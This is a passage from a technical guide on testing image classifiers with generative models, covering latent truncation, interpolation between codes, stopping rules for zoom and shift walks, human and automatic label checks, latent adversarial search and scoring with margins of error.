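where ψ = 1 leaves the code unchanged and smaller values bring it closer to the average. The order of operations matters. If the tester moves a code by αv and truncates it afterwards, the movement shrinks to ψαv, so with ψ = 0.6 a step of 5 becomes a step of 3. Truncating first and moving afterwards leaves the step at its full size.

Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how truncation affects classifier tests. They used StyleGAN2 models of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each setting, their program searched for 25 images that a classifier got wrong. It mostly did this by mixing a latent code with that of a rival class until the prediction changed. Two people then judged whether each image still showed its original class.

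Each cell below gives the share of valid images, their diversity (average LPIPS distance) and the number of valid faults per 100 starting codes.

| Setting | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 44%; 0.194; 2.2 | 92%; 0.240; 5.3 | 52%; 0.424; 4.7 |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80%; 0.152; 4.4 | 96%; 0.166; 6.1 | 68%; 0.383; 10.7 |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68%; 0.143; 3.8 | 100%; 0.170; 4.8 | 64%; 0.338; 13.5 |
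| Adaptive ψ | 60%; 0.252; 9.3 | 88%; 0.214; 13.0 | 52%; 0.421; 5.1 |
| Truncation alone | 76%; 0.156; 3.8 | 100%; 0.227; 26.8 | 64%; 0.386; 6.0 |

With ψ = 0.6, validity rose clearly on MNIST and somewhat on CIFAR-10, while diversity fell by 10% to 31%. One image out of 25 accounts for 4 percentage points, so the smaller differences between settings mean little. The adaptive setting lowers ψ for each code only as far as necessary. It found more valid faults per starting code on the two simpler datasets, but hardly any more on CIFAR-10, where a fixed ψ of 0.5 did much better.

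In the "truncation alone" setting, the program did no mixing and only lowered ψ until the classifier's prediction changed. This worked, so truncation can cause an error by itself. A tester should therefore keep ψ fixed for the whole walk, or an error could come from the truncation instead of the zoom.

The study did not involve zooms or shifts, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide. In position tests, truncation also pulls the layout towards the average, which removes many of the unusual sizes and positions that the test is meant to cover. Truncation also works badly with some generators. Brock and colleagues found that only 16% of the BigGAN models they trained worked well with truncated codes, and others produced oversaturated images. Adding a penalty that kept the generator's filters from overlapping raised the share to 60%. Jahanian and colleagues truncated moderately, to 0.5, when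 they compared step sizes, because this helped their detector.

### Interpolating between two codes

A tester can also take the codes of two images and generate images from the codes between them, instead of following a direction. For example, the two images might show the same kind of dog, one small and one large. This walk doesn't follow a named property, and the halfway image may not show a dog midway in size.

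The straight path between codes a and b is (1 − t)a + tb, with t running from 0 to 1. It passes too close to the centre, so codes near its middle are too short. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives the example of codes with 100 numbers, whose length is about 10. Two random codes are nearly at right angles, so the code halfway between them has length √(10² + 10²)/2, or about 7, which is more than four standard deviations below the typical length. Walking along a direction has the opposite effect and makes the code too long.

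White's solution is spherical interpolation, or slerp:

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] a + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] b,

where φ is the angle between the codes. If a and b have the same length, every code on the path has it too. In White's examples, the straight path gave weak images near the middle and slerp did not. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) compares the two on other image sets and also reports lost detail and more artefacts towards the middle of the straight path.

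Slerp can still pass through what White calls dead zones, because a code of normal length can lie in a region that the generator did not learn to turn into realistic images. Such regions are unavoidable if the training images form separate clusters with nothing in between, because the latent space is connected and a continuous generator can't map a connected space onto separate pieces. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that such a generator must produce some images that belong to none of the clusters. Any interpolation from one cluster to another has to pass through such images.

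The generator can make these regions small. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that a generator either learns to cover every cluster and produces some bad images in between, or drops some clusters. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) adds that the image changes very quickly in the gaps. The design in *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) relies on such fast transitions to keep hybrid images rare. A sudden jump in LPIPS between two steps is therefore a sign that the path is crossing a gap. BigGAN's class label prevents crossings from dogs to cars, but a single class can also have separate clusters, such as close-ups of a fish and pictures of people holding one.

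Bodin and colleagues extend interpolation to any number of codes. If a program adds independent codes with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the variance of each number in the sum is β = w₁² + w₂² + …, but it should be 1, so they divide the sum by √β. The value of β is 0.5 for the halfway point between two codes and 1/3 for the average of three. Slerp doesn't cover the three-code case.

The test used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 1,250 pairs of ImageNet photographs, with both photographs in a pair from the same class. Inversion first recovered a code for each photograph. A classifier recognised the right class in 3.9% of images on the straight path, 64.6% with slerp and 67.4% with the proposed correction. The FID scores were 199, 42.6 and 38.9, respectively. Slerp and the correction gave similar results because, for independent codes, they follow almost the same path with different spacing.

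Recovered codes need to be checked, because Bodin and colleagues found many that reproduced their photograph well but did not look like a random draw from a Gaussian. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the numbers in a code with the expected bell curve, and rejected codes with a p-value below 0.001. This avoided many of the poor in-between images.

How much the path matters depends on the model. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) presents a generator whose images stay natural even on the straight path, while images from comparable models with a conventional autoencoder get worse. In *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026), the part of the network that produces the image responds more to a code's direction than to its length.

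*Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) reports the most relevant result for position tests. Interpolating between the codes of two faces was reliable only if the faces had a similar structure and were in the same place in the frame. A position test needs end points where the object is in different places in the frame, so interpolation is a poor substitute for a shift direction. It can still be useful for exploring the variety within a class.

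### A stopping rule

The tester should set the limits before running the classifier, so that its errors can't influence the choice of range. The numerical limits here are reasonable starting values, not established standards.

1. Find the part of the code in which the direction has most of its weight. On a straight walk, keep the coordinate along the direction between −3 and 3. For larger movements, use a curved walk and stop at its end point at the latest.
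2. For each class, move about 200 codes in small steps and measure size, horizontal position and vertical position at every step. For rotation, measure the angle.
3. Mark a stall where a step adds less than a quarter of the movement that the first step added.
4. Mark a loss of realism where FID passes a fixed limit. Jahanian and colleagues used 22, but FID depends on the generator and the number of images, so a limit of one and a half times the score of the unmoved images is easier to transfer. Because 200 images are too few for a stable score, pool several classes.
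5. Mark a loss of the object where the detector finds it in less than 90% as many images as at the start.
6. Mark unwanted coupling where a property that should stay fixed changes by more than 5% of the image width or height, after allowing for the outward movement that a camera zoom causes.
7. End the walk one step before the earliest mark, separately for each class and each direction of movement.

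The result is a range in measured units, such as "Labradors, 0.7 to 1.8 times their original size". If a class stalls almost at once, as the pizza did, the tester should record it as untested, not passed.

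## Checking that the true label has not changed

The limits on a walk keep the object moving and the images fairly realistic, but a realistic image can still show the wrong class. If a Labrador turns into an equally convincing golden retriever, FID barely changes, and an object detector that labels both breeds "dog" gives the same output. The classifier then outputs "golden retriever", and the test records an error although the answer is correct.

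### Realism and class are separate questions

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call a test image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image need not be realistic. In their example, a digitally altered dog looks very unrealistic but is still recognisable as an animal. A valid image can also have the wrong label. A clear picture of a 3 is a valid input for a digit classifier, but it is useless as a test of 5s.

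A palace with warped windows is therefore a fair test as long as people who see it call it a palace. An image meant to show a palace is not a fair test if it shows a monastery, even if it looks flawless. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) likewise require only that an image unambiguously shows its class, and they count any error on such an image as a weakness of the classifier.

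An unrealistic image still makes the error harder to interpret, because the warped windows may have contributed more to it than the palace's size did. But if the true label has changed, the classifier may not have made an error.

### How a label changes

Zooming in can push the identifying part of an object out of the frame. ImageNet has separate classes for coffee mugs and cups, and a close-up that leaves out the handle could show either. Zooming out can shrink a teddy bear on a sofa until "sofa" is the better label.

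Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees can turn it into a 9, but its label is in doubt well before that, and at 90 degrees it is neither digit. The rotation limit should therefore be the angle at which people stop agreeing on the original label, which comes before the angle at which they agree on a new one. Rotating a mug in depth can also put its label in doubt by hiding the handle.

Because of entanglement, a latent direction may alter the object as well as move it. A zoom that also lengthens a dog's muzzle does not change the label if the class is "dog", but ImageNet has separate classes for more than 100 breeds, so the dog could end up looking like a different breed. The same side effect can change the label for some classes and not for others.

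Interpolation between classes always reaches a point with no agreed label. Somewhere between a 3 and an 8, the classifier has to switch labels, and switching there is not an error. Some tools search for such images on purpose, including the StyleGAN-based Mimicry, presented in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024). For these images, a score is more informative than a single label. In the experiments in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), people judged whether each picture was a digit at all, and the score was the share who said yes. In a separate experiment, people reported which digit they saw.

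### How people judged BigGAN's images

The 2020 study by Dunn and colleagues provides the most detailed human check of BigGAN images in classifier tests. They altered values inside the generator until a classifier output a randomly chosen wrong class. The check had four steps:

1. Discard any starting image that the classifier already gets wrong.
2. Show the starting image to five independent judges. Each chooses one of four descriptions: it shows the intended class, it shows something else, it is unclear, or it shows nothing meaningful. A button opens a web image search for unfamiliar class names.
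3. Discard the image unless a majority chooses the intended class.
4. Show the altered image next to the starting image, and let the judges who accepted the first vote on the second.

Across 16 combinations of classifier and generator layers, the judges saw an average of 192 starting images per combination and rejected 53 of them, or 28%. The classifier had already assigned all of these images to the intended class, so its agreement with the generator did not reliably predict what people saw.

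Dunn and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that people judged about 80% of the altered images to have kept their class. In the same passage, they say the experiments verify that the generator consistently produces the intended class, which is hard to reconcile with the rejection of 28% of the starting images. The 80% applies only to altered images whose starting image had passed, so a tester who skipped the check on starting images could expect only about 0.72 × 0.80, or 58%, of the tests to be valid.

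Even the 80% may be slightly too high. Only judges lenient enough to accept the original image voted on the altered one, and showing the two side by side encourages people to see the same object in both.

### What a wrong label does to the results

If the true label is preserved at a rate of 80%, about 20 of every 100 apparent failures do not count. Either the image now shows the class the classifier predicted, so the prediction is correct, or it no longer shows anything recognisable, so no prediction would be correct.

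A test that doesn't search for failures can have the same problem even if very few labels change. Let q be the share of images whose label has changed, and e the classifier's error rate on the rest. If the classifier stops giving the old label whenever the class changes, the share of apparent failures that are false is

q / (q + (1 − q)e).

Bad labels account for a larger share of apparent failures when the classifier is more accurate. With q = 5%, the share is 34% at e = 10% and 72% at e = 2%.

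### Riccio and Tonella's study

Riccio and Tonella compared five test generators on the image sets MNIST, SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. To keep the experiment manageable, every MNIST and SVHN test started from an image of a 5, and every ImageNet test started from an image of a pizza.

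The researchers recruited 220 assessors through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them looked at each image. For digits, the assessors chose from the ten digits and "not a digit". For ImageNet, the options were the expected class, the classifier's prediction, another real object or no real object. The researchers left out images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity or, for the second figure, about the label.

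In each cell below, the first figure is the share of images that people found valid, and the second is the share of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: brightness, patches, squares | 81%; 92% | 77%; 79% | 90%; 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: faint noise | 100%; 99% | 96%; 50% | 100%; 95% |
| Sinvad | Latent code | 100%; 58% | 90%; 9% | 60%; 83% |
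| Feature Perturbations (the method of Dunn and colleagues) | Values in a generator's first layers | 99%; 54% | 81%; 46% | 100%; 100% |
| DeepJanus | A vector drawing of the digit | 100%; 93% | 61%; 9% | Not tested |

Sinvad is the closest of the five to a latent walk, because it changes only the latent code. On SVHN, people recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. A check for realism would have passed nearly all of them. Riccio and Tonella suspect that Sinvad does worse than Feature Perturbations in some tests because it doesn't keep values within the range seen in training.

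The ImageNet results are much less certain. With 20 images, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. For Sinvad, the assessors agreed on only ten images. Leaving out the images they disagreed on also removes the most ambiguous ones, which makes the labels look clearer than they are. On SVHN, the two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images.

### GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models

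*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and diffusion models using the same search program, which randomly changed and recombined latent codes until a classifier made an error. Two assessors from a pool of 364 then checked each image by choosing from a list of classes.

For ImageNet teddy bears, with the larger of two step sizes, BigGAN produced 85 apparent failures. The assessors confirmed that 23 of them were valid and still showed a teddy bear. For pizza, they confirmed 44 of 99. They confirmed a higher share for a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on the two classes, with 46 of 87 for teddy bears and 63 of 73 for pizzas. The VAE's images were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas.

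On handwritten digits, however, the GAN did better than the diffusion model. Of the GAN's 96 apparent failures, 42 were valid and kept their label, compared with 12 of the diffusion model's 87.

BigGAN's results are far below the 80% that Dunn and colleagues reported for the same family of generator, probably for two reasons. Dunn and colleagues looked for the smallest change that caused an error, while this search could keep adding changes for 250 rounds. Dunn's judges also saw the original image beside the altered one, while these assessors had to pick from a list that included the classifier's most common wrong answers. Neither figure applies directly to a zoom or shift, so a tester has to measure the rate for each walk.

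### The available checks

| Check | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People | Several judges name the class | Slow, and judges disagree on ambiguous images |
| Second classifier | Its prediction has to match the chosen class | May fail on the same images as the tested classifier |
| Autoencoder | It has to reconstruct the image well | Ignores the label; rejects valid images with unfamiliar features |
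| Image-text similarity | Features have to stay close to those of the class name or the starting image | Can miss small differences between classes |
| Vision-language model | It answers a question about the class | Makes errors of its own, so people need to check a sample |
| Cap on step size | The step has to stay below a limit | Misses label changes below the cap and errors above it |

Autoencoder checks rely on a VAE reconstructing unfamiliar images badly. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) used such a check on pixel-based tests and rejected more than 90% of the MNIST digits that DeepXplore had covered with a patch. Riccio and Tonella later compared the verdicts of this validator and a similar one, SelfOracle, with human judgments and found 78% agreement overall. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the six that people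 had rejected, so they did no better than a program that always answers "valid".

*DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned validator that is meant to match human judgement more closely. According to *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), the validator predicts whether an image is valid but does not address whether its label has changed.

Duan and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, and used another vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick, as the judge. The judge is given the original image, its known answer and the altered image, and assesses whether the answer is still correct. It gets the tested model's output only in a later, separate question, so that output can't influence the first decision. For tests that altered only the image, the judge confirmed 86% to 92% of the apparent failures. In each of three tasks, people checked 40 of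 the confirmed failures and agreed with 35 to 37 of them.

They also used a filter that needs less computation. It keeps an altered image only if its features in OpenCLIP, an image-text model, have a similarity of at least 0.90 to those of the original. According to the judge, this raised the share of images that kept their answer from 86.5% to 95.4%. The changes to these images included new shading and texture, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well the filter would work for large zooms and shifts. A large zoom may change the features a lot without changing the class.

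Combined changes need their own check. In 8% of the apparent failures where both the image and the text were altered, each alteration alone preserved the correct answer, but the two together changed it. The same could happen when a walk zooms and shifts an object at once.

Capping the step size is the check that takes the least effort. According to the 2020 paper by Dunn and colleagues, a lower cap lets through fewer images whose true label has changed, but it also excludes genuine errors that need a larger change. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a tenfold larger initial step made images less valid or less likely to keep their labels. However, their search with the smaller step ran for more rounds and could increase the step when it got stuck, so the final distances may have differed less than the initial steps. Their result is therefore a weak reason to relax the cap on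 a straight walk, where α determines the whole distance.

### When the checker shares the classifier's weaknesses

Suppose neither the tested classifier nor the second classifier, used to check the label, can recognise small dogs. When the dog shrinks, the second classifier outputs a different class, so the tester wrongly concludes that the label has changed and discards an image that shows the kind of error the test was meant to find.

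Results from Dunn and colleagues (2021) suggest how serious this can be. Two ResNet-50 classifiers gave the correct class for only 27% and 24% of the generated images that EfficientNet-B4 had misclassified. If about 80% of those images were valid, using either ResNet as the check would have discarded most of the genuine failures. Both had an accuracy below 60% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a stronger classifier should discard fewer.

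Using the tested classifier to check the labels of its own test images is riskier still. Merabishvili and colleagues screened images partly by the tested classifier's confidence in the intended class, yet people rejected more than half of the untruncated handwritten digits that had passed. In one of their examples, the classifier gives the intended label to a digit that people can't recognise, but mislabels a truncated version that they can recognise.

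Duan and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the models they tested, and a filter with a different image encoder. Some risk remains, because models from different companies can learn the same tendencies from similar photographs.

An independent filter can also bias the result if it removes valid images that are hard to classify. The OpenCLIP filter removed about 9% of the images whose true label had not changed. If a classifier misclassifies 100 of 1,000 valid images, its error rate is 10%. If the filter then removes 90 of the 1,000 at random, the measured rate stays at about 10%. If it instead removes 90 that the classifier got wrong, 10 errors remain among 910 images, and the measured rate falls to about 1%.

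Such losses can be concentrated in one kind of image. On SVHN, both autoencoders rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's images that people had found valid, because those images were black-and-white drawings and the training images were colour photographs. The equivalent in a zoom test would be a filter that rejects valid images because their objects are unusually small or large.

### A checking protocol

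It is worth using five judges rather than two. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. Two judges are both right only 81% of the time, and usually disagree otherwise. The gain is smaller for ambiguous images, because judges tend to make the same mistakes on them.

The sample sizes below are suggestions based on ordinary sampling error.

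1. Ask five people to name the class of each starting image. Offer the intended class, its closest rivals, "something else" and "cannot tell", without indicating which answer is expected. Keep the image only if at least three choose the intended class. If BigGAN loses 28% of its images, 140 codes will leave about 100.
2. For each class and direction of movement, show the judges the last image of 60 new walks. If all 60 keep their class, the share of changed labels at that distance is below 5% with 95% confidence. If any label changes, shorten the walk and repeat with new codes.
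3. Run the classifier, then show the judges all of its apparent failures, or a random 200 if there are more. Mix in an equal number of images that it passed, and hide both the step size and the classifier's output. If 80% of 200 failures keep their label, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points.
4. Look for changed labels among the passes as well. If the image now shows another class and the classifier still outputs the old one, that is an error too, and the ordinary score misses it.
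5. If an automatic filter has removed images, show the judges 200 of those as well. Report how many still show their class and how many of these the classifier gets wrong.
6. Count images without a majority separately, as having no agreed label. Report the number of failures both before and after the human check.

Step 2 takes 6,000 votes for ten classes, with zooms in and out, if every walk passes at the first attempt. At five seconds a vote, this is a little over eight hours. A tester with less time can use a vision-language model for the first selection, but people should still check a sample of what it accepts and what it rejects.

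## Running the test and scoring the classifier

With a calibrated direction and a way to check labels, the tester can run the test itself:

1. Collect starting images and record the classifier's accuracy on them before any move.
2. Decide whether to move the images by fixed amounts, by random amounts, or by whatever amount a search finds most damaging.
3. Generate the moved images and a set of control images.
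4. Have judges check the labels of both sets without seeing the classifier's output.
5. Run the classifier on all the images with the same cropping and resizing.
6. Compute the scores and their margins of error, and report how many images dropped out at each stage.

### Fresh samples or real photographs

A fresh sample is an image G(z) made from a random code z. The tester can make an unlimited number of these and knows each code exactly, but people have to confirm the labels. A photograph already has a label, but the tester must first find a code that reproduces it, which is called inversion.

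Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) inverted photographs with StyleGAN2 in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*. They trained an encoder network to estimate the latent code of each photograph, then adjusted the estimate for 500 steps to reduce the pixel and LPIPS differences between the generated image and the photograph. This took 30 to 45 seconds per image, so 1,000 photographs would take 8 to 13 hours on one graphics processor.

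Reconstructed faces were good enough for the simple task of detecting smiles. A smile classifier was 93.6% accurate on the photographs, 92.2% on images made from the encoder's first guesses, and 93.4% after 500 steps. Accuracy stopped improving after about 250 steps, although the images kept getting closer to the photographs. But on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.0% on the photographs to 84.7% on their reconstructions. Chai and colleagues also report a substantial drop in accuracy on ImageNet.

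Their procedure has two drawbacks for tests of position and pose. They shifted each photograph to centre the object before inverting it, because generators reproduce centred objects better. Every walk therefore starts with the object in the middle of the frame, wherever it was in the photograph. Images with unusual poses, complex backgrounds and detailed textures were also among those that inverted worst, so a tester who discards bad reconstructions loses many of the poses the test was meant to cover.

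A close reconstruction can also be a bad starting point for a walk. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) compares an encoder trained only for accurate reconstruction with one that also keeps its codes close to those StyleGAN2 normally uses. For faces, the first encoder's reconstructions had an LPIPS distance of 0.17 from the photographs, and the second's had 0.23. But when 87 people compared images after an edit such as a change of pose, they chose the second encoder's as more realistic in 86% of cases. The results for cars and horses were similar. A tester should therefore look at edited images as well as reconstructions when choosing an inversion method.

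In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022) change the generator's weights instead of the latent code. They use StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN trained on all ImageNet classes. After inverting a photograph, they adjust the weights to bring the generated image closer to the photograph while pushing the classifier towards a wrong class. The generator's discriminators help keep the image realistic, and the process stops when the image reaches a set distance from the photograph. This takes about five minutes per image.

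On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, this lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for robustness from 77.1% to 57.7%. In a check of 40 images, people named the right class for 90% of the altered images and 95% of the originals. The changes included a missing eye on a mantis and missing text on an airship, so the result shows that the classifier has weaknesses but doesn't measure its sensitivity to zoom or position. When Christensen and colleagues changed only the latent code, without a named direction, the images no longer showed their original class. They illustrate this with only seven photographs, but it is a reason to check labels carefully after an unrestricted search through the latent space.

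For a zoom test, a tester could adjust the generator's weights to match the photograph, leave out the part that misleads the classifier, and then move the latent code. The adjustment is local, so the photograph's details may fade as the code moves far from its starting point.

Fresh samples are the better default for ImageNet classes. Inversion is worth the effort for faces or cars, or when the question is about particular photographs.

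### The baseline

A classifier often does worse on generated images, even before any zoom, shift or rotation. *CNS-Bench* reports that a ResNet-50 was 68% accurate on ordinary Stable Diffusion images of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose to 74% when the researchers fitted the text input for each class to ImageNet photographs.

The baseline can also be higher than the accuracy on photographs. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) trained a small network to tell bedrooms from churches. It was 98.0% accurate on photographs and 98.9% on generated images, perhaps because the generator produced mostly typical scenes.

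The tester should compare the classifier's accuracy on moved images with its accuracy on unmoved images generated from the same latent codes. For inverted photographs, the baseline should be the reconstruction, with accuracy on the original photographs reported beside it. Comparing moved images directly with the photographs would count the generator's effect on accuracy as an effect of the move.

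### Sweep, random sample or search

In a fixed sweep, the tester moves every image to the same set of measured sizes or positions. The result is an average at each one, such as "85% accuracy on dogs at half their original area". Each average applies to images from this generator that passed the label check. A sweep can miss a failure that occurs between two of those sizes or positions.

In random sampling, the tester draws the size of each move from a chosen distribution. The result is an average over that distribution, so it has little meaning unless the report states which one was used. If the distribution matches the variation in the photographs the classifier will receive, the average roughly estimates its accuracy in use. Random sampling is bad at finding rare failures. If a classifier fails on 1% of an object's possible positions, ten random draws have about a 10% chance of finding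 one.

In a worst-case search, the tester looks for any move that causes an error. One confirmed failure doesn't show how common failures are. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed a failure, and ruling that out requires a proof that covers the whole path.

For a single direction, a fine sweep is also a good search. More elaborate searches become useful when several directions can change at once.

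### How latent search developed

Most latent searches look for the smallest change to the code that causes an error:

minimise ‖z̃ − z‖ such that f(G(z̃)) ≠ y, while the image still shows class y.

Here z is the starting code, z̃ is the changed code, f is the classifier and y is the correct class. On a straight walk, z̃ = z + αw, so the search only has to find the smallest α that causes an error.

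Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) used an early version of this test in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They found an image's latent code and tried random codes around it, widening the search range until the classifier's prediction changed. A variant that started with a wide range and narrowed it took about a quarter of the time. Both methods work on any classifier that returns a label, without access to its internal calculations.

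Zhao and colleagues used the distance to the nearest error found as a measure of robustness. On handwritten digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.7% accuracy. The distance also rose with accuracy across 80 other networks. But the search did not check whether an altered image still showed the same digit, and they acknowledge that a large change can produce a different one. Some of the longer distances may therefore belong to images whose digit had changed.

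Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, started from fresh samples and added people to check the labels. In the version that aims for a particular wrong class, their search minimises

−log f(y_wrong | G(z, y)) + λ₁ · mean of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y | G(z, y)).

The first term pushes the tested classifier towards the wrong class. The middle term penalises any number in the code that moves more than ε from its starting value zᵢ⁰, which keeps the searches from all ending at the same image. In the last term, c is a second classifier, trained with the generator, that should still recognise the intended class y. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms.

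Song and colleagues tested two digit classifiers that had mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. For each digit, they collected 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong, and five people voted on each image. The votes confirmed the intended digit for 87% of the images collected for one classifier and 89% for the other, but for the digit 1 only 48% and 57%. These percentages measure how many of the images found by the search had a valid label, not how often the classifiers made mistakes.

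In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) searched over named attributes of real photographs, such as eyeglasses or age. They used generators with a numerical control for each attribute and set the controls by following the gradient of the classifier's error. The classifier predicted gender from faces and was 99.7% accurate on ordinary photographs. The table shows its accuracy on 500 photographs after this search, and after taking the worst of ten random settings.

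| Generator and attributes | Gradient search | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network, age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

In the fourth row, the gradient search missed many errors that ten random tries found. A tester who ran only the gradient search would have greatly overestimated the classifier's robustness. Engstrom and colleagues had the same problem with gradient searches over rotations and shifts. A random search that uses a similar amount of computation is therefore worth running alongside any gradient search, and reporting the results of whichever finds more errors.

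The random settings are also a check on the generator. Joshi and colleagues argue that, because the classifier was right on most random settings, reconstruction errors alone did not cause the classifier to misclassify images. This argument is reasonable for the Fader Networks but not for AttGAN with five attributes, where ten random settings were enough to cause an error on about two thirds of the photographs.

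### Latent-space metrics

Buzhinsky and colleagues turned these searches into a set of scores. Each has one version for generated images and another for reconstructed photographs.

| What the score measures | Generated images | Reconstructed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no change to the code | Latent generation accuracy | Latent reconstruction accuracy |
| Average distance to the nearest error found | Latent adversarial generation severity | Latent adversarial reconstruction severity |
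| Share of images with no error found within a set distance | Latent adversarial generation accuracy | Latent adversarial reconstruction accuracy |

They also measure accuracy under random changes, replacing each code z with

z′ = (z + εδ) / √(1 + ε²),

where δ is a second random code and ε sets the amount of noise. Dividing by the square root keeps the variance at 1, like the correction by Bodin and colleagues for combined codes. In the worst-case version, they shorten the code by the same factor and then follow the gradient to the nearest error. Distances are divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, so a typical code has length 1.

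Five small networks were trained for each of three tasks, some of them on noisy images to make them resist pixel changes. On photographs of faces, noise training more than tripled the average pixel distance to an error, from 0.0041 to 0.0143, but the latent distance hardly changed, going from 0.097 to 0.096. For faces and for scenes, latent robustness rose with accuracy on ordinary photographs but not with resistance to pixel changes.

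The networks were small and the face and scene tasks had only two classes each, so the pattern may differ for ImageNet classifiers. Image quality is another problem. With ε = 0.5, about half of the altered faces contained visible artefacts, even though their codes were more probable than the starting codes. For handwritten digits, the search had to go so far that it reached codes the generator had not been trained on.

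These distances cover all directions at once and depend on the generator, so a tester can't tell from a score of 0.097 how much smaller a face can become before the classifier fails. For zoom, position and rotation, the measured size, shift or angle is a better unit.

### Scores for a walk

Three scores are useful for a named direction.

**Accuracy at a given shift** is the share of valid images at that shift that the classifier labels correctly. A plot of this score against measured size or position is the main result of a sweep. *CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of classifiers can change with the size of the shift, which an average over the whole walk would hide.

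**Prediction consistency** is the share of moved images that the classifier labels the same as before the move. It doesn't require knowing the correct label, but it counts a repeated error as a success. A classifier that outputs "dog" for every image has a consistency of 100%. If the classifier labeled all the starting images correctly and the moves didn't change their true class, consistency equals accuracy on the moved images.

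**The failure point** is the smallest shift at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. *CNS-Bench* defines it as

s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c},

where X(S) is the image at shift S and c is its correct class. The distribution of failure points shows whether most images fail at about the same shift or at very different ones. For a direction that can go both ways, such as zooming in and out, each way needs its own failure point.

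A classifier can get an image wrong at one step and right at the next, so the share of images that have reached their failure point can be higher than the error rate at the current step. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong at the first step and a different 10 wrong at the second. Its accuracy is 90% at both steps, but 20% of the images have reached their failure point by the second.

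Recovery also makes binary search unreliable. Merabishvili and colleagues use binary search to quickly find a place where the prediction changes as they mix two latent codes. Suppose a classifier fails at step 3, recovers at steps 4 and 5, and fails from step 6 to step 10. A binary search from 0 to 10 tries steps 5, 7 and 6 and returns step 6, whereas testing every step finds the actual failure point, step 3.

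For many images, the classifier never fails within the allowed range. Their failure point should be recorded as "beyond the end of the walk", because using the last step would make the average too low. A median avoids this problem if the classifier fails on more than half of the images. Otherwise, the report can give the share of images that reached the end without an error.

### A worked example

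The numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 400 generated images of dogs, all classified correctly, and moves each until the dog covers half its original area. Judges confirm that 360 still show a dog, and the classifier is right on 306 of these. Its accuracy at this shift is

306 / 360 = 85%.

The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 360) = 0.037,

or about 3.7 percentage points. Dividing by all 400 images would give 76.5%, but this counts the 40 rejected images as errors by the classifier, although they may not show a dog.

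The judges may have rejected some images that did show dogs. If all 40 rejected images did, the accuracy would be between 76.5%, if the classifier got them all wrong, and 86.5%, if it got them all right. This range is worth reporting when an automatic filter rejects the images. In *CNS-Bench*, a filter based only on matching images to text removed 36% of the valid images in a hand-labelled set. It removed too many difficult images, which made the classifier's loss of accuracy look smaller than it was.

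The margin of 3.7 points assumes 360 independent images, one from each starting code. Taking ten steps from each of 40 codes would give 400 images, but images from the same walk tend to succeed or fail together. At 85% accuracy, treating all 400 as independent gives a margin of 3.5 points, but if every walk succeeded or failed as a whole, the true margin would be about 11. When a score combines several steps from each walk, the tester should calculate the margin by resampling whole walks.

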